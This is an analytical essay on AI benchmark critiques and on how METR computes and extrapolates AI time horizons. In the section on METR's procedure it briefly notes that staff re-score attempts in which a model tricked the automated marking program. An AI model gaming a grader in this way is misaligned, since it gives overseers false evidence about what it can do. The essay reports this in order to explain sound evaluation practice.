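In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues argue that no finite list of tasks can stand for seeing or understanding in general. The title comes from a children's book in which Grover, a *Sesame Street* character, visits a museum that is supposed to contain everything. Its rooms hold rather arbitrary collections, and a door marked "Everything Else" leads outside. Raji and colleagues see the same problem in benchmarks that researchers treat as measures of general ability. Two of their main examples are GLUE, a set of language tasks, and ImageNet, a collection of labelled pictures whose competition version has 1,000 categories, more than a hundred of them dog breeds. They want researchers to say which particular skills a test covers.

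The underlying issue is construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. Psychologists have argued for decades about whether IQ tests have it, and an Oxford-led review has since raised the same issue about hundreds of AI benchmarks. Raji and colleagues are right to object to the word "general", but a narrow test can still predict broader performance. A driving test covers only a few streets, yet people who pass it usually drive better on other streets than people who fail. Researchers can test whether a benchmark is similarly predictive by comparing its scores with success at other tasks.

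Grill's *Constructing Capabilities* (2024) examines how companies turn scores into "capabilities". When Google launched Gemini Ultra in December 2023, it advertised a capability called "general", with a score of 90 percent against 86.4 for its OpenAI rival. The scores came from MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Grill describes capabilities as "contested constructions", which companies and their critics build and dispute through tests, demonstrations and press coverage. Grill also calls them "situated accomplishments", because what a model achieves depends on who uses it and how. One person used ChatGPT to identify an illness that doctors had missed, but someone with different symptoms and a different prompt might get nonsense.

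Grill is most persuasive on conflicts of interest. The companies that gain from high scores also control access to the models and choose which results to publish. The financial stakes can be large. Google lost about $100 billion in market value in a day after its chatbot Bard made a mistake in a product showcase.

Grill is less persuasive about AI safety forecasts. Grill notes that when models reach a benchmark score sooner than a panel of experts predicted, people in AI safety use this as evidence that dangerous capabilities are urgent. But an early result, like the one on the MATH benchmark, shows that the forecasters underestimated the pace of progress, regardless of how people use it. Grill would have a stronger complaint if nobody in AI safety became less worried when a score arrived late, but gives no evidence of this.

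In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) recorded every benchmark that 11 developers chose to highlight in their announcements of 139 models released in 2025. They found 231 benchmarks, of which 146 (63.2 percent) appeared in only one developer's announcements and 89 appeared for only one model. Even the most frequently highlighted benchmark, the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, appeared in under half of the announcements.

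The developers also disagreed about what the tests measure. LiveCodeBench's creators call it a test of programming, but only 53.7 percent of announcements presented it that way. Some put it under "Reasoning", and xAI moved it from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence". Criticism of a benchmark seemed to have little effect on its use. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reported that published research contradicted the answers to about 29 percent of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard academic questions. More than 60 percent of the announcements that mentioned the benchmark came out after that report.

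Baack and colleagues conclude that benchmarks in these announcements serve less as measuring tools than as "flexible narrative devices". Developers had created or helped create 36 of the benchmarks they used to test their own models.

This kind of selection can mislead people even when every published score is accurate. Suppose two companies have equally good models, and chance decides which model wins each of 20 benchmarks. Each company then has a better than 99 percent chance of winning at least five. Each can advertise five wins and no losses by reporting only benchmarks it won.

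The 63.2 percent figure needs some care, however, because more than a quarter of the benchmarks came out in 2025 itself and some had little time to spread. Baack and colleagues also looked at only one year, so they cannot show whether developers used to agree more. They found no benchmark for bias or safety in the announcements, but that only shows what companies advertise, because they deliberately left out model cards, the technical documents where companies usually report such tests.

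The study also gives only limited reason to distrust METR's chart. METR sets the tasks, so a company cannot choose the tests on which its model looks best. METR's staff still make choices that affect the result, but they don't choose different tests to flatter each model.

Campolo objects more directly to trend lines. When models approach the top score on a benchmark, researchers build a harder one, and the steady climb resumes. People expect the future to resemble the present partly because researchers keep replacing tests that no longer show progress. This is a good reason to distrust an impression of smooth progress drawn from a series of different benchmarks. It matters less for time horizons, because adding harder tasks does not help a model complete them.

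*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) examines promises about artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which usually means AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. Ordinary hype forms around a product and often ends in disappointment. "Deep hype" is long-term overpromising about the transformation of civilisation, set so vaguely in the future that people today can hardly check it. People can tell fairly quickly whether a narrow technology such as insulin works, but promises about AGI are vague enough that someone promoting it can revise the definition, the uses or the date.

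Belsunces Gonçalves's examples include Sam Altman of OpenAI, who said in 2024 that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away, and a report that OpenAI and Microsoft had defined AGI as a system that earns at least $100 billion in profits. The concept fits such statements well but fits dated forecasts badly, since anyone can check a prediction like Cotra's about time horizons. Belsunces Gonçalves also argues that scaling-law research helped blur the line between fiction and fact, but engineers can check a scaling law against their next training run. Claims become hard to check again when somebody goes from predicting a score to promising a new age of abundance.

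Bender, whose essay with Gebru called that summer's announcements hype, had made the case at greater length with the sociologist Alex Hanna in *The AI Con* (2025). Bender and Hanna treat "AI" as a marketing term that lumps together very different kinds of automation. In their view, people who promise that machines will bring paradise and people who warn of extinction both exaggerate what the products can do. They advise readers to ask what a system automates, what its inputs and outputs are, how its makers evaluated it and who benefits.

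Extrapolators could ask the same questions without conceding anything. But the answers will not always show that the claim is exaggerated. A company can profit from a claim, support it with a poor test and still have built something that works.

### Made by people, and sometimes true

Critics of quantification claim that people make numbers, that they could have made them differently, and that the choice helps some more than others. These claims don't imply that the numbers are wrong. Porter ends the 1996 essay by denying that modern methods of quantification are "evil or false". Porter's point is that their causes and effects extend into morality, society and government.

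George Bohrnstedt observes in the National Academies' *Measurement in the Social Sciences* that even measures in physics are social constructs, because scientists have to negotiate standards. In the interview with Florin, for example, Porter recalls how leading scientists of the late nineteenth century fought over the ohm, the unit of electrical resistance. The British effectively won, with help from the international networks of British science and industry, and British manufacturers gained from it. Despite this political history, an engineer anywhere can use the ohm to predict how much current will flow through a wire.

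Whether a number is political is a separate question from whether it is reliable. In *A Theory of Measurement*, Cartwright and Bradburn describe measuring as assigning values "in a systematic and grounded way". People with an interest in the result may or may not do this. Grill also accepts that people can construct reliable knowledge, and gives the example of climate science, where researchers combine measurements, simulations, theories and experiments to produce "very strong and trustworthy facts". By that standard, an AI trend deserves more trust when independent groups find it using different tasks.

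Critics do not always keep these questions separate. Grill writes that "powerful actors try to make these capabilities real", because belief in them attracts investment. This is plausible as a description of marketing, but a model's ability to write a working program does not depend on anyone's belief in it, since the program either runs or fails.

### Does the critique predict anything?

Extrapolators complain that critics could raise these points against any number. METR's chart has makers and funders, but people also made Naam's comparison with company records, which doubters like, and Baack and colleagues' figure of 63.2 percent. Baack and colleagues had one author sort the benchmarks into categories, though the others reviewed the results. A fact about a number's origin is evidence against the number only if that fact is more common among bad numbers than good ones. If industry funded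 nine in ten sound benchmarks and nine in ten unsound ones, industry funding would not be evidence about a benchmark's quality.

The second part of the complaint is that extrapolators make predictions with dates attached and can be embarrassed by them, while critics mostly do not. Grill did suggest in 2024 that trust in leaderboards might decline as performance claims stagnated after their constant rise, but the claims have kept rising.

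Some critics reject the demand for predictions. Porter wanted to explain why officials adopted cost-benefit analysis and Merry wanted to know whose experience an indicator leaves out, and neither needed a forecast to do so. This is a fair reply, but someone who makes it cannot then use Porter or Merry to argue that AI progress will soon slow down.

A better reply is that the critique does predict where a number will fail. Commercial face-analysis systems once looked highly accurate on test sets that contained few dark-skinned people. Anyone who asked whom the test sets left out would have expected more errors on those faces. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru built a more balanced set and tested three commercial systems on it in 2018. The systems misjudged the gender of darker-skinned women up to 34.7 percent of the time, and that of lighter-skinned men at most 0.8 percent of the time. The researchers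 needed new numbers to show this, but they knew where to look because they had asked who made the original numbers and whose faces were used.

Goodhart's law can be tested too. If researchers have spent years tuning their models to one test, scores should fall on new questions of the same kind. Benjamin Recht and colleagues checked this in 2019 by building a new ImageNet test set with the original procedure. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the models ranked in nearly the same order, and gains on the old test set came with larger gains on the new one. They concluded that years of tuning had not caused the drop and that the new pictures were probably slightly harder.

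In 2024, researchers led by Scale AI, a data company, wrote a new version of a popular set of school arithmetic problems. Some models' scores fell by up to 8 percentage points, which suggests that they had partly learned the old questions. The leading models showed little sign of this. In both experiments, scores on the old questions could exaggerate a model's ability, but much of the measured progress carried over to new questions. Critics who conclude from an inflated score that the progress was an illusion therefore go beyond this evidence.

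The critique also gives readers more reason to discount some scores than others. Distortion should be worst when a company picks the test, can train for it and profits from the result, as with many of the announcements that Baack and colleagues studied. It should be milder when outsiders write new questions and keep them private. But critics seldom say how large the discount should be. Until someone does, forecasters can't apply it or find out whether it is wrong.

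## People who fit neither camp

Some critics have done their own counting to work out how large the discount should be. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) began *Gender Shades* by checking who appeared in two existing sets of test photographs. In IJB-A, which a US government agency had released as a geographically diverse set, 79.6 percent of the people had lighter skin and only 4.4 percent were darker-skinned women. In the other set, Adience, 86.2 percent had lighter skin.

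They then built their own set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, all countries with many women in parliament. A dermatologist made the final decision on each person's skin type using the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, which doctors use to judge the risk of skin cancer. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3 percent of the new set.

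In April and May 2017 they tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that label faces as male or female. The table gives the percentage of faces each product mislabeled.

| | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 6.3 | 10.0 | 12.1 |
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8 | 34.5 | 34.7 |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0 | 0.7 | 12.0 |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7 | 6.0 | 7.1 |
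| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

The top row depends heavily on who is in the set. If IBM's error rates for the four groups stayed the same but the set had the same mix of people as IJB-A, IBM's overall error would be about 5 percent instead of 12.

Buolamwini and Gebru looked at South Africa separately because the portraits from Rwanda and Senegal varied more in pose and lighting, which might have explained the gap. The South African portraits were consistent and showed a wide range of skin types, but Microsoft's product still got 23.8 percent of the darker-skinned women wrong and made no mistakes on anyone else. Chance is also an implausible explanation, because IBM's 34.7 percent error rate represents about 94 of 271 women. Buolamwini and Gebru did not conclude that skin colour itself confuses the software, since darker skin may go with face shapes or ways of presenting gender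 that were rare in the training photographs.

### Counting against institutions

In *Statactivism*, Bruno, Didier and Vitale (2014) gave a name to social movements' use of statistics. They distinguish disclosure, which uses figures to denounce a state of affairs, from affirmation, which uses them to turn people in scattered situations into a recognised group. The later *Gender Shades* arguably does both, since it exposed a failure and reported a separate error rate for darker-skinned women.

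In an older example, from 1970s France, the CGT, a large union federation, thought that the official price index reflected what middle-class families bought, so it published its own index based on workers' spending. *O "estatativismo" como uso militante da quantificação* (Didier and Bruno, 2021) describes how negotiators used both indexes in wage talks for a time. The CGT changed the basket of goods but kept the official method, and Didier and Bruno call this kind of critique reformist rather than radical. Buolamwini and Gebru made a similar choice when they kept the companies' two gender labels despite calling them reductionist. That made their result harder for the companies to dismiss, but it also meant that the error rates could not show whether anyone should sell such software.

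Didier and Bruno are arguing partly with fellow critics who reject numbers altogether, which they think leaves a powerful tool to people who already hold power. They also count it as statactivism when employees quietly bend the rules for reporting their own performance. The law schools that gave jobless graduates temporary work did something similar, but sociologists describe that as a harm done by rankings. People seem to see gaming a number as resistance or corruption depending on who does it.

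Desrosières (2014), in *Statistics and Social Critique*, adds that people who propose an alternative number need allies as well as accuracy. In 2007 a group of French researchers and activists proposed replacing the search for a "real" unemployment figure with a wider count that included people in inadequate jobs, but they had too few scientific, political and administrative allies to establish it. Desrosières, who worked at the French statistics office, also worried that research on how statistics are made had wrongly seemed to discredit them.

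Like capability scores, *Gender Shades* was made by people with a purpose and uses debatable categories. By Bloor's symmetry rule, critics should ask the same questions about both. Critics mostly welcomed *Gender Shades*, and *The unseen Black faces of AI algorithms*, a commentary in Nature, says it "kick-started sweeping changes" in AI ethics. They probably welcomed it partly for political reasons, since the result embarrassed large companies and confirmed what many critics already suspected.

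A researcher can refute the claim that a product works on everyone by finding one group on which it fails, and 1,270 portraits are plenty for that. To establish that a model can do a programmer's job, a researcher needs evidence about the whole job, and METR's 228 tasks are a thin sample of it. This difference is a better reason to ask for more evidence in the second case, and it applies whoever produced the number.

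This defence covers only the narrow claim. In 2017, Buolamwini and Gebru tested software that classifies people by gender, and they called for further work on whether the gaps appeared in other tasks. Someone who cites their 34.7 percent error rate to show that police software misidentifies a third of Black women today is stretching a test result as far as any AI company does.

### People who want better tests

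*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), an Oxford-led review of AI benchmarks, aimed to improve measurement, though people sometimes quote it as a case against measurement. The review started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, up to 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and GPT-4o mini, a small language model, narrowed them to 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers then chose 445 papers that introduced a benchmark or substantially changed one, and answered a fixed list of questions about each.

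Most of the papers (78.2 percent) defined what they were trying to measure, but 47.8 percent of those definitions were contested, such as that of "harmlessness". Fewer than 10 percent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 53.4 percent of the papers offered evidence that their benchmark measured what it was supposed to, and 16.0 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

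In the Oxford Internet Institute's *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated* (2025), lead author Andrew Bean says that without better measurement it is hard to know "whether models are genuinely improving or just appearing to". That is fair for small differences. On a test of 200 questions, luck alone will often put one of two equally good models three points ahead. But luck could not have produced the rise from 5 to 50 percent on the MATH benchmark. The missing statistics matter much more for choosing between this month's two best models than for drawing a trend over several years.

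Contested definitions are a more serious problem for trends, because a score can rise steadily while people disagree about what it measures. The reviewers themselves had difficulty applying abstract categories. When two of them independently read the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies and research groups release outside the big conferences, so it doesn't cover METR's chart.

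Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K, the set of school arithmetic problems that Scale AI's researchers later rewrote, "generally valid" for grade-school mathematics, though leaked questions have probably inflated scores. They are more doubtful when people move from claims about "math problems" to claims about "logical reasoning". Their remedies include keeping some questions private, analysing the mistakes, and testing separately for other skills that affect scores, such as following a complicated answer format.

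Some AI researchers now borrow psychologists' methods for measuring traits that can't be observed directly. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) treats a capability as a "construct", like a personality trait. If several benchmarks measure mathematical reasoning, a model that does well on one should do well on the others (convergent validity), and scores on them should be less closely related to scores on tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). A latent factor model represents each score as a hidden ability multiplied by how strongly the test depends on it, plus an error specific to the test. Researchers can estimate these quantities and may find that a supposed mathematics test mostly measures something else.

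People who use benchmarks at work already treat the same score differently depending on the decision. *More than Marketing?* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 19 people in research, product development and policy. Academics generally thought public benchmarks were suitable for tracking research progress, but people in product and policy often found them inadequate for substantive decisions. A low score could stop a company from deploying a model, but a high score did not guarantee deployment. The sample was small and American, and was recruited partly through the researchers' own networks. Still, the behaviour is sensible, because a model that fails an easy test will probably fail at the job, while one that passes may still fail at something the test didn't cover.

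### Capability and its spread

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, built this distinction into a general account of AI progress in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which separates progress in methods from progress in applications. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10 percent on the bar exam, the qualifying test for American lawyers. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this reveals "remarkably little" about whether it can practise law, because the exam gives too much weight to subject knowledge and too little to practical skills that are hard to test.

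Narayanan's slides on *AI as Normal Technology* describe the steps between a method and its effects. Language models are an invention, and a code editor built on them is an innovation. Diffusion follows, first as individuals use the editor to make simple apps and later as people change how they work. Each step can take years, so Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change the economy gradually, as electricity and the internet did.

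The strongest challenge to this account is that an AI company can use a new model in its own research immediately, while a hospital may need years to adopt it. If rapid change begins in AI research, slow adoption by hospitals and law firms will not hold it back, at least at first. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the *AI 2027* team at the AI Futures Project, disputes six of the essay's claims, including that advanced AI would spread slowly once it existed and that there are strict "speed limits" on progress.

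Even so, when some members of the two teams spent two days at a workshop in July 2025 looking for strongly held disagreements about the near future, they found none. In November they published a joint article, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), with the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini, who wrote the first draft. The article uses "strong AGI" to mean systems that can do virtually everything people can, just as well but faster and cheaper.

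| Subject | What they agreed on | What they still disputed |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | AI may outscore the best humans on most existing tests by 2027 or 2028 | How far the scores are from real usefulness |
| Strong AGI | It will probably not arrive before 2029, but life would not be normal if it arrived within a decade | The *AI 2027* authors' median dates ran from 2030 to 2035, while Narayanan and Kapoor did not expect it soon |
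| The economy | AI will be at least as important as the internet, and its spread is generally good | Whether something much bigger will quickly follow |
| Alignment (making AI behave as people intend) | Nobody has solved it, and people should treat every system as possibly misaligned | Whether other controls would still work on strong AGI |
| AI that automates AI research | Rapid progress in secret would be dangerous | Whether it would cause an explosion of progress or run into limits such as too little real-world data |

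They also agreed that AI should not control critical systems on its own, that companies should be more open and accept audits, and that governments need more technical expertise. None of them would be very surprised if AI still could not reliably book a flight to Paris at the end of 2029.

Opponents can agree on a forecast and both be wrong. For example, the two teams expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. Any important theorem that AI agents prove largely on their own before then counts against both teams.

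Narayanan and Kapoor are less willing to forecast the longer term. When the *AI 2027* team asked about the world of 2035 and 2045, the two replied on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that such scenarios are "only a meaningful activity within their worldview". Yet in the joint article they expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. They also concede that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI starts improving itself, so evidence of faster AI research counts against them by their own standard.

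### What the number is used to claim

Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about benchmarks have led them to design new tests. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) argue that benchmarks can understate as well as overstate what AI can do. Their project, CRUX, gives AI agents long, messy tasks in the real world. In the first trial, an agent built an iPhone app and published it in Apple's App Store. The researchers counted two errors, one of which a person had to fix. A month before publishing their findings, they warned Apple that agents might flood the store with spam.

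The second study gave agents the central question of a good unpublished research paper and asked the paper's authors to grade the results. *Evaluations and Measurement* (MINT Research, 2026) reports that the graders rejected agents' papers and that the CRUX team had recorded its predictions beforehand. A few rejections do not show how quickly agents are improving, and authors may be hard on a rival answer to their question. But the study tests the disputed ability much more directly than a multiple-choice exam. The AI safety funder Coefficient Giving partly funds CRUX, so anyone who dismisses optimistic AI results because of that money would have to dismiss these unflattering ones too.

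People also object to numbers from their own side. Yudkowsky, who expects superhuman AI to be catastrophic, attacked "biological anchors", a forecast of when AI will arrive based on estimates of the computation in brains and evolution. METR publishes caveats about its own chart. Kapoor and Narayanan, who measure AI for a living, object to basing policy on estimated probabilities of extinction. In these cases people disagree about the conclusions drawn from a number, and hardly anyone accepts or rejects numbers in general.

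*AI 2027* treats RE-Bench and HCAST, two sets of programming and AI research tasks, as important evidence about when AI will automate AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that an AI with superhuman scores on a programming benchmark may still be unable to replace software engineers. Both could be right, because the tasks resemble some of the work inside an AI company much more closely than they resemble a software engineer's whole job, let alone a lawyer's. The same score can therefore be decent evidence about when AI will automate AI research but poor evidence about whether it can replace software engineers or lawyers.

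## What METR's time horizon measures

How much anyone can conclude from METR's time horizon depends on how METR calculates it. Possible errors that would change the slope of the trend line matter far more to a forecaster than those that would move the whole line up or down.

### From the stopwatch to the curve

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks. The shortest, such as picking out the shell script from four file names, take a programmer a few seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes 9 minutes, and writing a script to convert data from one format to another takes 56 minutes. One of the eight-hour tasks is to make a program for testing trading strategies run about 30 times faster.

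METR hired programmers, machine learning engineers and security specialists with an average of about five years' experience. They made 558 attempts at the longer tasks and succeeded in 286. METR ignores the failures and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives extreme values less influence than an ordinary average. If one person takes 30 minutes and another two hours, the geometric mean is 60 minutes and the ordinary average is 75. METR had no usable timings for 21 tasks, so its researchers estimated their length.

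Each model then attempts every task about eight times (six in METR's current procedure), using software that lets it run commands and edit files. A program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. If a task is scored on a scale, the pass mark is roughly the score a competent person achieves. METR's staff also look for attempts in which the model tricked the marking program, and re-score them.

METR next fits a logistic curve, which assumes that a model's chance of success falls smoothly as tasks get longer:

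P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs, and h and β are two numbers that METR estimates separately for each model. When t equals h, the formula gives one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. β controls how steeply success falls as t increases. The formula can be rewritten as ln(P/(1 − P)) = β(ln h − ln t), which is a straight line when plotted against ln t. METR chooses the h and β that make the observed passes and fails most likely. It gives less weight to each task from a large family of similar ones, so that twenty variants of one puzzle do not dominate the estimate.

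Rearranging the formula gives the horizon for any success rate q:

t_q = h · (1/q − 1)^(1/β)

For 80 percent, this is h · (1/4)^(1/β). In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, and its other figures imply an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. That makes β roughly 0.6 and gives this curve:

| Time a person needs | Predicted success of Opus 4.6 |
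|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% |
| 70 minutes | 80% |
| 4 hours | 66% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 24 hours | 40% |
| 48 hours | 30% |

The decline is very gradual. A model with the same 12-hour horizon but a β of 1 would succeed on 80 percent of three-hour tasks, making it a much more useful assistant. The last row is guesswork, since METR had no tasks longer than 30 hours.

A 50 percent success rate is an average across tasks, and a model's chance of success can vary widely from one task to another. METR found that GPT-5, whose horizon was then a little over two hours, always succeeded on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

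The last step is to fit the log plot's straight line to each model's h and release date:

log₂ h = a + (release date)/d

Kwa and colleagues estimated the doubling time, d, at 207 days, with a 95 percent interval of 166 to 240 days. They calculated the interval by randomly resampling the task families, tasks and attempts 10,000 times and refitting the line each time. The line ran from GPT-2, with a horizon of 2 seconds, to o3, with a horizon of 110 minutes.

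As Fithian points out, METR does not use release dates to estimate the horizons, so their exponential growth is an empirical finding rather than a product of the method. Fithian criticizes the horizon estimates but does not dispute that finding.

### How far off is a working month?

Kwa and colleagues extended their trend line to a working month of 167 hours, which they expected models to reach between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Going from one hour to 167 hours requires log₂ 167, or about 7.4, doublings. That would take 4.3 years if the time horizon doubles every seven months, or 2.5 years if it doubles every four.

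Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about an hour in early 2025, so doubling every seven months gives mid-2029 and doubling every four months gives the second half of 2027. An error in the starting point matters less. If the true horizon had been 30 minutes, the date would be one doubling later, or four to seven months.

Later estimates of the doubling time were shorter. In January 2026, METR estimated 131 days (interval 107 to 161) for models since 2023, and 89 days for models since 2024 alone. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* predicted that the pace would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of companies' computing budgets and could no longer grow so quickly.

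That slowdown had not appeared by METR's update of 20 November 2026. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports a doubling time of about 3.6 months, which is almost exactly tenfold a year. Faisal also reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. A working month, or 167 hours, is a little over two doublings away. If both figures are right and the pace holds, models will reach it around the middle of 2027, a year before the early end of the 2025 forecast.

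### Can the tasks still tell the best models apart?

In the first half of 2026, METR's tasks became too easy to measure the best models precisely. In its February progress report, METR (2026) called even the enlarged task set "nearly saturated", meaning that the best models passed most of it. METR's interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, overlapping by nearly seven hours with the interval for its predecessor, Opus 4.5, which ran from 2.8 to 12. In May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos to the chart, it warned about readings above 16 hours.

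People have quoted METR's time horizons to the minute, though the estimates are much less precise than that. The introduction to AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast interview with one of the method's inventors, gives the horizon of Opus 4.5 as 4 hours and 50 minutes. By the end of that month, METR had revised it to 5 hours and 20 minutes. In METR's January note on limitations, one of the 2025 paper's main authors says they have "no idea" whether the true figure is 3.5 hours or 6.5 (METR). Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise, because a batch of unusually easy tasks raises every model's score. But the author still sees little sense in asking whether a new model is 10 or 20 percent ahead of the last one.

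METR's later note on modelling recalculated the Opus 4.6 figure in several defensible ways, some of which appear below.

| Change to the calculation | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| None | 12 hours |
| Count every task under 15 minutes as solved | 9 hours |
| Correct for errors in the human times | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Use only tasks that METR has kept private | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Keep to private tasks and correct the human times | 5 hours 20 minutes |

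The second row credits the model with successes it did not have, yet its 50% horizon falls by three hours. Opus 4.6 occasionally failed very easy tasks, and the logistic formula can fit those failures only by making the whole curve slope more gently. A gentler curve stays above 50 percent out to longer task lengths, where METR had almost no tasks to constrain the fit. When the easy failures are counted as successes, the curve falls more steeply, so the 50% horizon shrinks while the 80% horizon nearly doubles to over two hours.

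A mistake that METR corrected in March 2026 worked in much the same way. METR's fitting program penalized large values of β, which made every curve slightly too shallow. Removing the penalty cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20 percent.

The private tasks matter because a company could have trained its model on the public ones, which make up about 15 percent of the set. Anthropic told METR that it had not done so. Nearly all the difference comes from a handful of AI research tasks on which Opus 4.6 did far better than Opus 4.5. On two of them, Opus 4.5 succeeded at most 25 percent of the time, while Opus 4.6 succeeded every time. METR suspects that Opus 4.6 is good at this kind of work. If so, the gain is legitimate, but a few tasks still added almost five hours to the model's estimated time horizon.

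All of these figures fall inside METR's published interval, the last one only just. The interval was honest, but very few people repeated it.

The November update added much longer tasks, so it can measure progress that the old set could not. But according to Faisal, METR had to estimate most of the human times, presumably because paying people to spend weeks on test problems is slow and expensive. For some of the older tasks, METR's staff wrote down an estimate before anyone was timed, and about 80 percent of those estimates fell within a factor of four of the true length. A factor of four is two doublings, or seven months of progress at the current pace.

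### Objections to the level and the meaning

METR partly accepts Witkin's criticism of how it recruited and paid its human testers. It says that it asked them to work as fast as they could, but that their times are probably longer than an expert would need at work, because the testers were new to each task.

Kwa and colleagues had measured this effect on a small set of repairs to METR's own software. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. Models performed about as well as the contractors' times would predict, and worse than the maintainers' times would predict. For a company whose staff know their own software, a 12-hour horizon therefore corresponds to something like 40 minutes to two and a half hours of their work. If the same factor applies at every task length, correcting for it delays the trend by 10 to 18 months, given a doubling time of 131 days,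 but does not change its slope.

Some of METR's choices lower the measured time horizon. Leaving out failed attempts makes tasks look shorter than they are, since the people who gave up might have needed much longer. ErnestScribbler found that counting the failures raises horizons by 28 to 47 percent. METR left them out because testers often failed for reasons unrelated to difficulty. Using ordinary averages would add roughly another 25 percent. Witkin is right that the level of the horizon is unreliable, but it isn't obviously too high when measured by how long the tasks take someone new to the work.

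Witkin also objects that the tasks are unrealistic because they are self-contained, precisely described, and can be marked by a computer. METR agrees and has tried to measure how much this matters. Kwa and colleagues scored the longer tasks on 16 features of messy real work, such as a changing environment or limited resources. Among tasks of the same length, models did worse on the messier ones, but the trend over time was similar for messier and tidier tasks. METR later found that success rates drop substantially when someone judges the whole result instead of running an automatic check, because a program can pass the check and still be something no colleague would accept.

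The January note gives a more basic reason why realism is hard. AI companies train their models on huge numbers of automatically scored tasks, so METR's tasks will overstate the models' abilities unless they are more realistic than the companies' own. The judgment tasks in the November update, which people had to score, are one way around this, but there are only a few so far. Faisal reports that METR's Matt Putz told MIT Technology Review that this kind of work is far harder to study, especially with numbers.

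METR's figures also vary widely between domains, which is why Epoch AI is cautious about how far the recent speed-up extends. The horizon for mathematics is close to the one for software, but the horizon for operating a computer by sight is 40 to 100 times shorter. The January note puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

A skill whose time horizon is 40 to 100 times shorter than programming's is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings behind. At 131 days per doubling, it would reach today's programming level in about two years. This estimate assumes that the skill improves as quickly as programming does, and METR has repeated measurements for only a few domains. If the pace is the same, the objection limits what the time horizon means, but if the skill improves more slowly, the objection concerns the rate of improvement.

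Human time may also be a poor guide to difficulty. In OpenAI's SWE-Lancer benchmark, which consists of paid freelance programming jobs, a job's price did not predict whether models succeeded, though one would expect price to reflect the hours a job takes. The note's author still doesn't know why. On METR's own tasks, by contrast, the logarithm of human time accounts for about 80 percent of the variation in average success rates. A horizon measured in hours therefore makes sense for work like METR's tasks, but perhaps not for work like the SWE-Lancer jobs.

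Gary Marcus and many others have criticized the 50% threshold as too low for a system to be useful. METR accepts this point, and its January note says that some tasks are worth automating only above a 98% success rate. But METR replies that the trend is nearly the same at a higher threshold. In the 2025 paper, 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, but they doubled every 204 days, compared with 207 days for 50% horizons.

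This reply has merit, but METR estimates only two numbers for each model, so the 80% horizon is not an independent measurement. Getting better at very hard tasks can even lower a model's 80% horizon, because it makes the fitted curve shallower.

The data are insufficient to measure time horizons at higher success thresholds. The formula gives Opus 4.6 a 99% horizon of about 19 seconds, but METR estimates that measuring one properly would take around 300 very different tasks at each length, with well under 1% of them faulty. If 2% were faulty, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would be zero.

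A 12-hour time horizon refers to how long a task would take a person. The most common misunderstanding is that the model works alone for 12 hours, but models usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do. METR wants tasks whose steps depend on each other. A thousand one-hour sums would not count as a thousand-hour task, because people could divide them among themselves. Newsroom America reports MIT Technology Review's view that METR's chart was often misread because its measures are complicated.

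### What could tilt the line

An error changes the slope only if it affects long tasks differently from short ones, or new models differently from old ones. METR usually answers that its tasks vary so much in length, by a factor of roughly 10,000, that even such an error would have little effect.

Errors in METR's task times would change the long trend only modestly. For example, if its times for the longest tasks were three times too long and its times for the shortest were correct, fixing the error would remove 1.6 of the 11.7 doublings between GPT-2's time horizon of 2 seconds and o3's of 110 minutes. The doubling time would rise from 207 days to about 240, still at the edge of the published interval.

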